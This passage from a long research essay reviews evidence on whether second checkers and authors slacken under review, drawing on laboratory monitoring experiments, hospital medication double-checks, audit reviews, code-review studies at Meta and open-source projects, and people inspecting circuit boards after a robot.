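Cymek, Jahn and Manzey therefore ran their own version with 36 participants, who each also had two other tasks to do alone. The automation made 144 decisions over about 48 minutes, all of them correct. People working alone fully verified 112 decisions on average, or 78%, while people with a partner verified 85, or 59%. Together, the pairs verified 125, or 87%, counting any decision that either partner had checked. This was not significantly more than one person working alone. If both partners had checked independently and as diligently as someone working alone, they would have covered about 95%. The second person therefore added only about half the expected gain.

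In the worked example, two people at k = 0.8 reduced their care from 0.80 to 0.44 and together did worse than one person. The laboratory participants started from nearly the same level but fell only about half as far, and the pair did about as well as one person or slightly better. The comparison is loose because the worked example used invented numbers, but it suggests that people reduce their care less than they would if they acted strictly in their own interest.

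Pairs were clearly ahead at first, but people working alone then verified more decisions as they got used to the task, while people with partners verified slightly fewer. After about eight minutes, most of the pairs' lead had gone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they later said they had felt, although people with partners had done a quarter less checking. Like the students in Darley and Latané's experiment, people with partners gave little sign in their answers that the presence of others had affected them.

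In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) then tested whether expecting individual feedback would help in a similar setting. Paired participants who were told that only the team's performance would be evaluated checked less than people working alone and found 25% fewer automation failures. The two partners' combined result was no better than one person's. Paired participants who expected individual feedback after the experiment checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their teams outperformed a single person.

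It is not settled why the effect is larger here than in the blinded inspection. The blinded inspectors also knew that somebody else was doing the same job and that only the joint result counted, yet they kept searching. Having other tasks to do can't fully explain the difference, because the first and second checkers in the blinded chemical-plant experiment had other tasks too. The automation may explain it, since both people in the control room were checking a system that seemed to work well, so each was in effect already the second checker after a reliable worker. An operator and an approver who both check an agent's change are in the same situation, except that they check it in turn.

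### Blinding and individual feedback as remedies

Blinding prevented loafing in the chemical plant, where second checkers otherwise cut back sharply on checking. It made little difference in the image search, where they hardly cut back. Blinded pairs found 70% of the targets in the last quarter and nonblinded pairs 67%. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of real mammography screening, in which blinded second readings detected marginally more cancers but also produced slightly more false alarms. An organisation would therefore gain most from blinding where approvers are busy and have come to trust the people whose work they check.

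An approver has to see the change itself, but the review tool could hide the author's test report and any colleagues' approvals until he has recorded his own view. For the shop's migration, he might have to write down how many rows he expects it to delete before seeing what the author says. This takes time, since he would sometimes repeat work that the author has done properly.

Individual feedback probably takes fewer resources. Participants in the 2018 experiments received their feedback only at the end, so the expectation of feedback kept them checking. A team would create a similar expectation by promising to trace each fault found in production back to the review and to tell the approver privately what he had missed. The expectation might be weaker, because feedback in the laboratory came within hours and covered everything a person had done. Production failures are rarer and come later,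 and some will involve faults that no reading of the diff could have revealed. Planted faults would give quicker and fairer feedback.

### Consequences for the three-part claim

There is fairly good evidence that second checkers slacken under certain conditions. They check less carefully when they can see the first checker's results and have learned that these are reliable. The drop was largest when they also had other work to do, and without that work it was small enough to be chance. When second checkers could see the first checker's misses, they kept up their effort or did better. Approvers of changes by trusted colleagues often meet all the conditions for slackening, so the second part of the claim is plausible for them.

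The first part has little support here. First checkers did as much as people working alone in both of Cymek's image experiments, in both chemical-plant experiments and in Bertović's materials test. They may have done more in the one image experiment where a partner would see their marks. In the experiments on parallel checking, people did relax before they knew what a partner had done, but they were monitoring an automated system and nobody was going to inspect their individual work.

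None of this research directly tests the third part, false beliefs. The scripted partners were as reliable as they appeared for most of the session, so a second checker could reasonably rely on them. The belief that the partner was reliable became false only in the last quarter of Cymek's nonblinded experiment, and the participants then seem to have adjusted. They could adjust because they were doing the same job as the partner and could come across a target that he should have marked. An approver who wrongly assumes that somebody has counted the rows has no comparable way to find out, unless he counts them himself.

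### How far the results carry over

The groups were all small, with about 20 people per condition in Cymek's image experiments and 18 in the 2016 control-room experiment. That is enough to detect large differences reliably, but not moderate ones. An experiment that found "no significant loafing" could therefore have missed a drop of perhaps a tenth, which could still matter to a company that releases thousands of changes a year. The coloured frames in the image task may also have kept differences small by giving everyone the same sense of how long to spend.

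Most participants were students who worked for about an hour with a stranger or an imaginary partner. Colleagues who have reviewed each other's code for years have had much longer to build up trust, and the control-room results suggest that relying on a partner can increase with time. Cymek adds that people may feel less observed at work than in a laboratory, which could also make them loaf more. On the other hand, missing a letter E has no consequences, and professionals may try harder when a mistake would harm somebody. Targets were also more common than in practice. A tenth of Cymek's images contained one, while the rate in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

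The most serious limitation in applying these experiments to authors is that every first worker inspected something that already existed. An author can also introduce faults, and one who relies on review may accept a riskier shortcut or leave a guess unexamined, as the shop's developer did with the unmatched orders. An experiment with prepared images cannot measure that kind of carelessness.

A lapse by the first worker also does less damage in the laboratory. Both inspectors look at the same image, so the second has a fair chance of finding what the first overlooked. The author of a change often knows things, or can find them out, that the approver cannot see in the diff. If she skips the row count, he is unlikely to make up for it by reading carefully. A drop in effort too small to detect among 20 students searching for letters could therefore matter more in code review.

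Testing is also a smaller part of an author's job than searching was of an inspector's. Most of her effort goes into making the change work, and skipping a check leaves her more time for the next feature. That should make slackening more tempting, although first checkers in the chemical plant also had other tasks and did not slacken. Under the rival claim, an author should slacken less, because she has more to lose from looking careless than a participant paid €20 to mark letters on a screen.

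## Double checks in hospitals and audit firms

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it, and audit firms have senior colleagues review each auditor's work. Unlike the students in the laboratory, these nurses and auditors do this work for a living, sometimes with the same colleagues for years. Nursing offers evidence on how compulsory checks work in daily practice. Auditing is closer to authorship, because the auditor produces written work that a senior colleague will judge.

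### Drug checks in a Sydney children's hospital

Westbrook and colleagues (2020) report the most detailed observation in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. The study counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except wrong timing.

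For most drugs, hospital policy required an independent check. The second nurse had to verify the order, the calculation and the prepared drug without hearing the first nurse's answers, much as in the laboratory's blinded checks. The researchers called a check "primed" if the first nurse gave away any of these details, such as the drug's name. Of the 3,563 doses that required a check, 92.5% got a primed one, only 1% got an independent one, and the other 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. Vague instructions were not the reason so few checks were independent, because the policy explained independence at length and included a flow chart, although some nurses may not have read it.

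| Doses | Number | With at least one error | Errors per 100 doses | With potential for moderate or serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check required, double-checked | 3,332 | 41% | 72 | 11.3% |
| Check required, incomplete or none | 231 | 42% | 71 | 13.4% |
| Check optional, double-checked | 416 | 26% | 29 | 7.5% |
| Check optional, incomplete or none | 1,161 | 34% | 37 | 6.6% |

Compulsory checks had no detectable benefit. After adjustment for 13 features of the patient, nurse and setting, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison group had only 231 doses, so a worthwhile benefit could have gone undetected.

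Voluntary checks did better. The odds of an error were 29% lower, mainly because there were 17 wrong doses per 100 administrations, compared with 29 without a double check. Westbrook and colleagues also found lower potential severity overall. In the raw counts, however, the whole reduction was in minor errors, and errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm were slightly more common among double-checked doses.

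Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day, at a cost of A$2.7 million a year.

### Possible reasons for the missing benefit

Mutual reliance could explain the result for compulsory checks, since each nurse knows that a colleague is also handling the dose. It could also explain why voluntary checks did better, since a nurse who asks for one is probably unsure about something, and the colleague may realise this. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask.

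But the researchers compared only errors in the doses that patients received. They did not report how many mistakes the first nurse made before the check or how many the second nurse caught. Careless preparation followed by good checking could produce the same 72 errors per 100 doses as careful preparation followed by useless checking.

Priming could explain missed errors even when neither nurse reduces her effort. A second nurse who has just heard the drug's name and dose may see what she expects to see. The two nurses also share a chart and the habits of their ward. If everyone there prepares a drug differently from how the manufacturer instructs, neither will notice anything wrong.

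Some errors also happen after the check or in steps that it leaves out. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and passed it. The other 15 suggest incomplete checking more than inattentive checking. Mistakes made later, while giving the drug, accounted for a third of the lapses that contributed most to clinically significant errors. Many of these involved setting an infusion rate. They are somewhat like a migration that looks fine until it runs on real data.

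Nurses' choices about which doses to check could also hide a benefit. If they skip compulsory checks mainly on doses they consider safe, the double-checked doses were riskier from the start, and a useful check will look useless. The adjustments covered factors such as interruptions and route of administration, but not the nurse's own sense of risk. With voluntary checks, the bias could go either way. Nurses may have chosen the doses they were unsure about, which would make the checks look less effective than they were. They also double-checked more often when they weren't multitasking, which would make the checks look more effective if the adjustment was imperfect.

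*Patient Safety Solutions' More Caution on Double Checks (2020)* objects that the Sydney hospital required checks for 69% of doses, far more than most hospitals do, and that such a broad rule probably makes the checks perfunctory. It recommends compulsory checks only for a few dangerous drugs or for steps where mistakes are likely, such as calculations. The breadth of the rule makes the study less applicable to other hospitals but more relevant to software companies that require approval for every change.

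In contrast, *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. Yet units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked all drugs, which is hard to explain if the checks themselves caused the difference. The survey relied on the units' own reports, and a unit that looks harder for errors will report more of them.

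### Trials of double checking

Koyama, Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. In one, observers followed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, and the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. Another was a small simulation, and the third reported only how closely nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

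The review includes three randomised trials, and all of them lean towards double checking:

- Kruse and colleagues (1992) alternated single and double checks on geriatric wards in Australia and covered 129,234 doses. They recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. They took their counts from charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. The Sydney observers, with different patients and a broader definition, found more than 200 times as many.
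- Modic and colleagues (2016) studied 5,238 insulin injections in an American hospital. The odds of an error were 28% lower with double checks, but the difference shrank to 15% and lost significance once they allowed for the same nurse giving many injections. Nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while the researchers searched the records of the other group, so the comparison favoured double checking.
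- Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. With a required double check, 33% of pairs caught a wrong dose and 100% caught a wrong drug. With a single check, 9% and 54% did.

Of the three studies, only the simulation allows a comparison with what two independent people would achieve. Two nurses who each had a 9% chance of spotting the wrong dose would together catch it about 17% of the time. For the wrong drug, a 54% chance each would give about 79%. The double-check pairs did better than both figures, whereas mutual reliance would have made them do worse. But the 33% and 9% detection rates for the wrong dose come from just seven and two pairs catching the error. The groups also handled different drugs, insulin and midazolam, and nurses may be warier of insulin whatever the rules require.

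The second nurse sometimes helped the first and sometimes hindered them. According to Patient Safety Solutions, first nurses who were confused by the order always consulted their partner when a double check was required, whereas those in the single-check group often dismissed their doubts. In other cases, the second nurse, who tended to be older and more experienced, talked the first out of a justified concern, and some second nurses hurried the first. Koyama and colleagues report that pairs found both errors more often when they checked independently than when one primed the other.

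Staff can also do most steps of a double check reliably but often skip an important one. In a British children's hospital that Alsulami and colleagues observed, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Recalculating a dose takes more work than comparing a label with a chart, and a colleague standing nearby may not notice whether anyone has done it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

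Dropping the second check in a hospital is a rough test of risk compensation, because nurses who had relied on it should become more careful. One Australian hospital in the review counted four errors in seven months of double checking and five in seven months of single checking. Westbrook and colleagues mention a cancer centre in Singapore that recorded six to eight errors a year before it ended compulsory double checks and four afterwards. These results could mean that nurses doing the first check became more careful, or that the second checks had never caught many errors. The counts are far too small, and too dependent on voluntary reporting, to show which explanation is right.

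The evidence is weak, but it does not support the strongest claim, that adding a second person makes the result worse. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepted in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that good studies were lacking, but argued that hospitals should keep using independent double checks judiciously.

### What nurses report

Armitage (2008), in *Double checking medicines*, reviewed 991 reports of drug errors and interviewed 40 health professionals at a hospital in northern England. Thirty-four of them discussed double checking at length and considered it inconsistent. Their explanations fell into four groups: deference to authority, reduction of responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

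Only reduced responsibility corresponds directly to diffusion of responsibility. Automatic processing is closer to habituation. A junior nurse who defers to a senior one may have checked thoroughly, found the mistake and kept quiet. These causes need different remedies, but they are hard to separate in an interview because a nurse who signed without looking may not know whether she was rushed, bored or trusting.

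Interviews can't show how large the effect is either. Nurses don't know how carefully they would have worked without a partner, and people with partners in the control-room experiment showed little awareness that they had cut back. People could also overstate the effect, especially when explaining an error afterward. The error reports show checks that failed but not how many succeeded. Armitage concluded that double checking should be selective and systematic.

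### Auditors who expect a review

In an audit firm, a less senior auditor, called the preparer, gathers evidence about a client's accounts and records it in workpapers, along with a conclusion. A more senior reviewer then judges the workpapers. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) compared preparers who expected to discuss their work with a reviewer in person, those who expected an electronic review, and those who expected no review. This comparison is close to the test needed for the first part of the claim.

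Preparers who expected to meet their reviewer made better judgements and felt more accountable than those who expected an electronic review or no review. They were less efficient, but also less likely to be swayed by the previous year's workpapers. Auditors can be tempted to copy last year's conclusion, much as the shop's developer accepted that unmatched orders were left over from old tests. Preparers who expected an electronic review generally did not differ from those who expected none.

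The face-to-face result supports the rival claim that review makes authors more careful. The electronic result supports neither side, because expecting a review made preparers neither more nor less careful. Electronic review may have had no effect, or a little extra accountability may have cancelled out a little risk compensation. Either way, even the small reputational reward in the worked example is not a safe assumption.

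A pull request is more like the electronic review than the meeting, so whether the rival claim holds for code may depend on how the review takes place. The comparison is imperfect because online workpapers and email were fairly new to auditors in 2004, while many developers have worked with written reviews for their whole careers. The whole team can also often see comments on a pull request, which may make an author feel more exposed than an auditor whose file goes to one manager.

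### Reviewers who know that the preparer is biased

Michele Frank and Vicky Hoffman of the University of Pittsburgh tested how reviewers respond when they have reason to distrust a preparer. According to the American Accounting Association's *Audit reviews aren't as effective as generally thought*, the participants were 119 audit managers from two of the largest firms, with about nine years' experience on average. They reviewed a case about an electronics maker whose inventory might have lost value. Some saw a preparer's recommendation to leave the recorded value unchanged, and others saw a recommendation to reduce it by $1.2 million.

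Half of each group also learned how the preparer felt about the client's controller, the person in charge of its accounts. The preparer who favoured no reduction liked him from an earlier job, and the one who favoured the large reduction had found him arrogant and unpleasant. The evidence in the workpapers was the same throughout.

| What reviewers knew | Average reduction after "no reduction" advice | Average reduction after "$1.2 million" advice |
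|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the preparer's feelings | $119,200 | $183,103 |
| The preparer liked or disliked the controller | $42,000 | $357,333 |

Reviewers who did not know about the preparer's feelings were not significantly influenced by the recommendation. The two recommendations were $1.2 million apart, but these reviewers' averages differed by about $64,000, or 5% of that gap. Among reviewers who knew, the difference was about $315,000, or 26%. Unawareness of the risk is unlikely to explain this larger difference, since 38 of 40 experienced auditors in a separate group said that such feelings could bias a preparer.

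Frank and Hoffman attribute this to an "ironic rebound", in which trying to disregard something keeps it in mind. They also suggest that reviewers may absorb the preparer's liking or dislike of the controller. A more ordinary explanation is that reviewers treated the preparer's opinion of the controller as evidence about whether to trust the client's figures. The researchers tried to prevent this by setting the earlier relationship at another company and describing the client's staff as competent, but the controller's character would still be relevant in his new job.

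The experiment measured reviewers' final judgements and did not show that they read the file less closely. Personal bias also differs from carelessness, because it skews a recommendation in a known direction, while a careless author's mistakes could be anywhere. Even so, the reviewers moved towards the preparer's advice despite having good reason to discount it, which is a warning for an organisation that plans to label an agent's work as unreliable and rely on approvers to allow for that.

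### Nursing and auditing compared

The nursing evidence comes from real work under pressure, where people repeat the same check many times a day. But a nursing double check differs from approving a change, because both nurses can examine the drug itself and the first is mostly carrying out a doctor's order. An audit reviewer, like an approver, often has only what the preparer chose to write down. The audit experiments also controlled what each person expected or knew, so they are better evidence of cause. However, they used set cases, in which careless work could not harm a client or an investor.

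The audit experiment is therefore the better evidence about the author, and it found no drop in effort. The Sydney study gives reason to doubt that an approver's compulsory second check achieves much once it has become routine, although it cannot show that reliance on the first nurse is the cause.

Findings from the two trades also seem to conflict on whether preparers should explain their work to the person checking it. Audit preparers did better work when they expected to explain it in person, but a nurse who explains what she has prepared primes the colleague about to check it. A software team could try to avoid this conflict by starting with a blinded check and having the author talk the approver through the change only afterwards, so that the author still expects to explain it in person.

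## Review of code written by people

Code review leaves fuller records than nursing or auditing. A review tool keeps each version of a change, each comment and the time of each approval, so researchers can study thousands of reviews without watching anyone work. The records are much better evidence about approvers than about authors, because authors do most of their testing before they upload anything. Researchers have mostly had to rely on asking authors about what they do.

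### What authors say about being reviewed

For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers in ten countries about why they felt answerable for the quality of their code. They gave four main reasons: their own standards, professional integrity, pride in good work and their reputation. Only reputation depends on other people seeing the code. One engineer said she took care even though "no one will ask me if the code is not clean", because later developers would have to understand it. An author like her has little reason to take less care, or more, because someone will review the code.

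The rival claim, that review makes authors more careful, assumes that they care about their reputation, and other research suggests that they do. Bosu surveyed open-source developers for a dissertation and found that coding-related factors did the most to shape their impressions of each other. In *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025) had 20 engineers review each other's code and then interviewed them. The engineers had to manage their emotions after negative comments, and did so by reframing the criticism, talking it over, avoiding it or becoming defensive.

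An author can protect her reputation without testing more. Alami, Jensen and Ernst cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's argument that people who expect to justify themselves often adjust their account in advance to suit the audience, or choose whatever is easiest to defend. One of their interviewees said that senior engineers sometimes passed code that broke a rule, as long as it was readable and had no big mistakes.

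The researchers also ran four focus groups with 23 other engineers, who played roles such as junior developer or team lead and reviewed code together. The interviewees had mostly spoken of their own accountability, but the focus group participants spoke of sharing it. One participant said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author". The researchers conclude that accountability passes from the individual to the group once a review begins.

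Shared accountability could make people more or less careful, depending on whether the approver adds to the author's responsibility or takes some of it away. In the worked example, far more faults escaped when the author and approver split the loss than when each cared about all of it. The participant's "also" suggests adding, but how people describe responsibility in a discussion may not match how carefully they work. The shift from "I" to "we" is hard to interpret, because the researchers questioned different people in the two settings, and people in a group naturally say "we". The groups could not show any effect on testing, because the researchers had written the code for the peer reviews and the participants had nothing to test before handing it over.

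In the second hour of each session, the participants discussed reviews that ChatGPT had written of code they had supplied. This led them to imagine working without a human reviewer. One expected to be "the only person responsible", which would be a reason to take more care, but another expected less accountability, because no reputation would be at stake. The first comment fits risk compensation and the second fits the rival claim, though both are guesses about how people would behave.

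### The ego effect and annotated changes

Jason Cohen, who founded the review-tool company Smart Bear Software, used the term "ego effect" for the rival claim that developers do better work when they know a colleague must review it. According to Embedded Artistry's *Social Effects of Peer Review* (2016), a set of reading notes, developers improve immediately under this added pressure because nobody wants to look bad, but spot checks don't work unless the chance of being checked is high. The notes contain no measurements.

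Cohen did collect data on authors who prepared for review. He told Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers at Cisco Systems had used his company's tool for 2,500 reviews over ten months, on 3.2 million lines of production code. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had first annotated the change with comments for the reviewers. Those reviews turned up "barely any" defects, according to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which gives the company's account. Cohen explains in his book, as quoted on mikeconley.ca, that authors have to rethink the whole change to annotate it, and so find most of the defects themselves before the review begins.

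If Cohen is right, many authors could have found their own mistakes by looking again. Review would then improve their work by prompting them to explain it. Similarly, the audit preparers did better when they expected to meet their reviewer.

A low defect count could also mean that reviewers missed more. In annotations, authors say which files to open first and defend their reasons for each change, which could prime reviewers as the Sydney nurses primed their colleagues. Careful authors may also be more likely to annotate, or people may annotate changes they already understand well. Asking a random half of authors to annotate would deal with this selection problem, and counting the defects found after release would show whether reviewers had been misled.

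If the shop's developer had been required to write "this deletes orders left over from old tests" about her migration, she might have realised that she had never checked this. She might also have written it without a second thought, and the approver would have read her guess as a fact.

Every change in this comparison went through review, so the Cisco figures don't show whether authors test more or less than they would without it.

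### Why repositories rarely show testing

Repositories seem to offer the missing comparison, because some changes reach the product without review. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025, cites a finding that unreviewed commits are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. If review made authors so careless that it did more harm than good, we would expect reviewed commits to introduce defects more often.

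But developers do not choose at random which changes skip review. An urgent fix made in the middle of the night is more likely to go in unreviewed and to be wrong. The finding also combines what authors do with what approvers do. Authors who expected a review might have tested less, and reviewers might have caught the extra faults and many others. The released code would still be better, and no one could tell from the defect counts that the authors had tested less.

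An author's own checks usually leave no trace in the repository. If the shop's developer counts the rows with a query, her change looks the same as one from someone who never counted them. Automated tests do leave a record, but they run regardless of how careful she has been. A researcher can see any new test she adds, but the rival claim predicts that authors will put extra effort into such visible work.

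Missing reviews are easier to find, though not always with certainty. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, excluded one open-source project because they could link only 39% of its commits to a review. An unlinked commit may have had no review, or the tool may have failed to link the two. A very short review may mean that the approver did not read the change, or that they had already discussed it with the author.

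### An experiment on authors' care

None of these studies compared how much authors test when a review will follow and when it won't. To measure this, a company might randomly assign each author a 10%, 50% or 100% chance of review on low-risk changes for a month, and tell her the chance before she starts work. It would log the tests and queries she runs and save a copy of each change as submitted. Engineers who don't know the author's group could then count the faults in that copy.

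Risk compensation predicts that authors will test less as the chance of review rises, while the ego effect predicts that they will test more. If Embedded Artistry's notes are right about spot checks, a 10% chance of review should produce little improvement.

One more group would help to separate the two effects. Its authors would know that an anonymous engineer would correct any faults without revealing who made them, so they would expect their faults to be caught but have no one to impress. If they tested less than authors with almost no chance of review, but authors who expected a colleague's verdict did not, both effects would be real and would partly cancel out. The audit results are a reason to add another group, of authors who expect to explain their change in person. The same method would work at a company where a separate testing team checks changes after developers finish them.

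Some of the tasks should contain a hazard that the diff doesn't show, like the guest orders. Otherwise, authors who expect review might look more careful only because they have polished what the reviewer will see.

The experiment would also need to be much larger than the laboratory ones. Suppose authors with little chance of review run the necessary check in 80% of tasks, and authors certain of review run it in 72%. A company would need about 440 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same authors did several tasks each. A large software company could run such an experiment, but it would have to accept that some changes would go live without review.

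### What approvers do and skip

There is more evidence about approvers, but most of it concerns whether they respond and how long they look. Alami, Jensen and Ernst mention a simulation by Kitagawa and colleagues that modelled review as a snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift and each would rather the other did the digging. The simulated reviewers took part when the benefit seemed to outweigh the effort. This is the same free riding as in Varian's models. Because the result comes from a simulation, it shows that the idea is coherent but not that real reviewers behave this way.

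In an experiment by Baum and colleagues, summarised in the same article, reviewers did worse on larger and more complex changes, and their ability to find faults spread over several places in the code was related to their working memory. An approver may therefore miss a fault in a very large change despite trying as hard as he can.

Review tools make it difficult to tell whether approvers run the code. The projects in Thongtanunam and colleagues' study use Gerrit, where reviewers post comments and give a score between −2 and +2, neither of which shows whether they tried the change out. The researchers counted only people who posted comments as reviewers, so someone who ran the code, found nothing wrong and left only a score would be missed. The Linux kernel's "Tested-by" tag is more informative because it records testing separately from reading.

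*The burden of proof for code reviews*, an undated post by a developer, argues that a reviewer should presume a change to be correct if it comes with good tests and passes them. Questions about whether the code works frustrate him because he feels he has already shown that it does, and he thinks reviewers could answer many of them by running the code themselves. His complaint suggests that some reviewers neither trust the tests nor run the change. This is one person's experience, and his rule would encourage reviewers to rely on the author, since they would start by believing that the author's tests were sufficient.

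Defects regularly get past approvers. Thongtanunam and colleagues studied six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack, and kept only modules in which every change had been reviewed. Depending on the release, 18% to 40% of those modules had at least one defect that developers fixed after release. The figures don't show how many defects the reviewers had caught, or whether more careful reading would have caught the rest.

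### Naming one reviewer at Meta

Meta has run the most direct field test of diffusion of responsibility in code review. Its developers can send a change to a whole team without naming a reviewer, for example when they don't know who could best judge it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, 2023) suspected that each team member would leave the review to someone else.

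In the spring of 2023, researchers randomly divided about 12,500 authors into two equal groups. In one group, changes sent to a team still went only to the team. In the other, software also named one person, chosen at random from the three it ranked most suitable. Naming a person reduced the time in review by 11.6%, counting waiting and active reviewing but not the time the author spent on revisions.

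Authors were randomly assigned to groups, so differences between careful and careless teams can't explain the result. One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other reviews, but Rigby and colleagues found no significant slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer.

Some of the gain may have come from sending the change to someone who knew the author's work, rather than from making one person responsible. The software ranked people largely by how much time they had spent looking at the author's changes and how many reviews they had been assigned. Naming a random member of the team would have better isolated the effect of responsibility.

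Naming one person made someone act sooner, apparently without making the review more hurried, but there is no sign that it made the review more careful. Like Darley and Latané, who recorded whether and when students went for help, the Meta researchers measured how soon somebody acted. To make sure that nobody was rushing, they also recorded how long reviewers looked at each change, and found no significant difference (p = 0.37). They did not report how many faults the reviewers found or missed.

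An earlier experiment at Meta is relevant to workload, which Cymek thought might explain why second checkers cut back on checking in one laboratory task but not in another. In the winter of 2023, the researchers gave half of 28,000 authors a list of suggested reviewers that ranked less busy people higher. The top-ranked people who ended up reviewing had done about 18% less reviewing in the previous week. Reviewers did not spend significantly more time on each change (p = 0.85), and the changes did not get through review any faster.

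The new ranking, which listed less busy reviewers first, was a weak test of Cymek's explanation. Time spent on other reviews is only part of a developer's workload, and authors often skipped the less busy person when somebody further down the list knew the code better. They picked the first name for 20% of changes, compared with 30% under the old ranking. Microsoft had earlier reported that a similar system made reviews 14% to 21% faster, so the effects may also differ between companies.

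Viewing time did not change significantly in either of these experiments, or in one from spring 2022 that tested a more accurate way of suggesting reviewers on 82,000 changes. Perhaps small changes in procedure don't affect reviewers' habits. The measure is also crude, since it covers only time on the review page. If an approver downloaded the shop's migration and spent half an hour running it on a copy of the data, Meta's figures would leave out the most useful part of his review.

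### More reviewers or more expert ones

If responsibility diffuses, a change with four reviewers might get less scrutiny than a change with one. Counting reviewers and faults in a repository can't settle this, because teams ask more people to review code that has broken before or that handles passwords and payments. Risky files could have both more reviewers and more faults even if every extra reviewer helped. A researcher can adjust for the size of a file and how often it changes, but not for a manager's feeling that a change is dangerous. Adding a second reviewer to randomly chosen changes would avoid the problem. Meta's experiment did not test this, since it varied whether one person was named, not how many people read the change.

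Thongtanunam and colleagues studied contributors' expertise rather than the number of reviewers per change. They treated a developer as lacking expertise in a module if she had written no more than 5% of its changes in the six months before a release and had done no more than 5% of its reviewing. Modules with a larger share of these developers were more likely to have defects after release, even when the analysis allowed for module size, the amount of code changed and how widely the changes were spread.

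Reviewing code seemed to count as experience. Between 13% and 58% of the people classed as minor contributors by authorship did a substantial part of the reviewing. Modules without defects tended to have many people who wrote little but reviewed a lot.

This finding suggests a different reason why extra reviewers might help less than expected. If the third and fourth people on a change barely know the module, they may read it as carefully as anyone and still miss what is wrong. But the defects may also have come first, since a module in trouble may attract helpers from all over the project. The study shows only an association, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

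### What each side assumes about the other

The third part of the claim, that author and approver hold false beliefs about each other's checks, has the least direct evidence. None of these researchers asked both people what they thought the other had tested and compared the answers with what the other had actually tested. Developers do seem to start from different assumptions, though. *The burden of proof for code reviews* argues that once the tests pass, the reviewer must show that the code is wrong, while Matter Labs puts the burden on the author. A developer who moved between teams with different rules could easily expect checks that nobody on the new team makes.

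Alami, Jensen and Ernst found a similar difference in emphasis. Authors spoke of their pride in producing error-free code, while reviewers concentrated on whether the code met the team's standards and followed good practice. An author who expects her reviewer to search for errors may therefore be relying on him for something he doesn't see as his main task.

Meta tries to replace such assumptions with information by having authors submit a test plan with each change. The plan lists the steps the author took to check the change and gives reviewers a guide to testing it themselves. A reviewer who reads that the author tested nothing can send the change back. But the plan is the author's own account, and a reviewer could decide because of it that he need not test anything. It is most likely to mislead when it is true but incomplete. The shop's developer could honestly write that she had run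 the migration and that all the tests had passed, and the approver might not think to ask which database she had used.

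## Experiments in which the first worker is a machine

An approver may expect a different quality of work from a machine than from a person. If he expects mistakes, he has reason to look harder, as in the worked example. But if the machine's work has looked sound so far, he may relax, as second checkers did when their human partners were reliable.

In some experiments, people inspect products that a machine has supposedly inspected already. In others, people are shown human-written code, and researchers change only who or what they name as its author. The experiments also measure different things, including how much trust people report, how long they look and how many faults they find. Each of these can change without the others, and only the number of faults found shows whether a check works.

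### Circuit boards inspected after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Twenty of them double-checked boards after an industrial robot arm called Panda and saw a red square around each defect it had supposedly found. The other 22 worked alone while the robot handled a different set of boards.

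The robot only appeared to inspect the boards, because the researchers had prepared its marks in advance. Participants watched it carry a webcam from board to board, and could hear it behind a partition once they started work. The 320 pictures contained 96 defects. The robot marked all 72 in the first three-quarters of the session and missed 5 of the 24 in the last quarter.

The software recorded effort in the same way as in Cymek's letter search. Both groups uncovered about 90% of the image area and sped up from about 19 seconds per picture at the start to about 11 at the end, with no significant difference between them on either measure. But of the five defects that the robot had missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average and missed 15%, while people following the robot found 3.3 and missed 34%.

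Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept up the routine of searching but processed less of what they saw. They cite an earlier experiment in which people working with an automated assistant called up the information that would have exposed its error, but missed the error and had no idea what they had uncovered. They also cite pilots who looked at the autopilot's mode display without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation. An approver could likewise scroll through every line of a migration at his usual speed and take in very little, and viewing times like those Meta recorded would not reveal it.

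This explanation is an inference, because nobody measured mental effort. The low-prevalence effect could also explain the result, since people following the robot had seen 240 pictures with no unmarked defects, while people working alone had been finding defects throughout.

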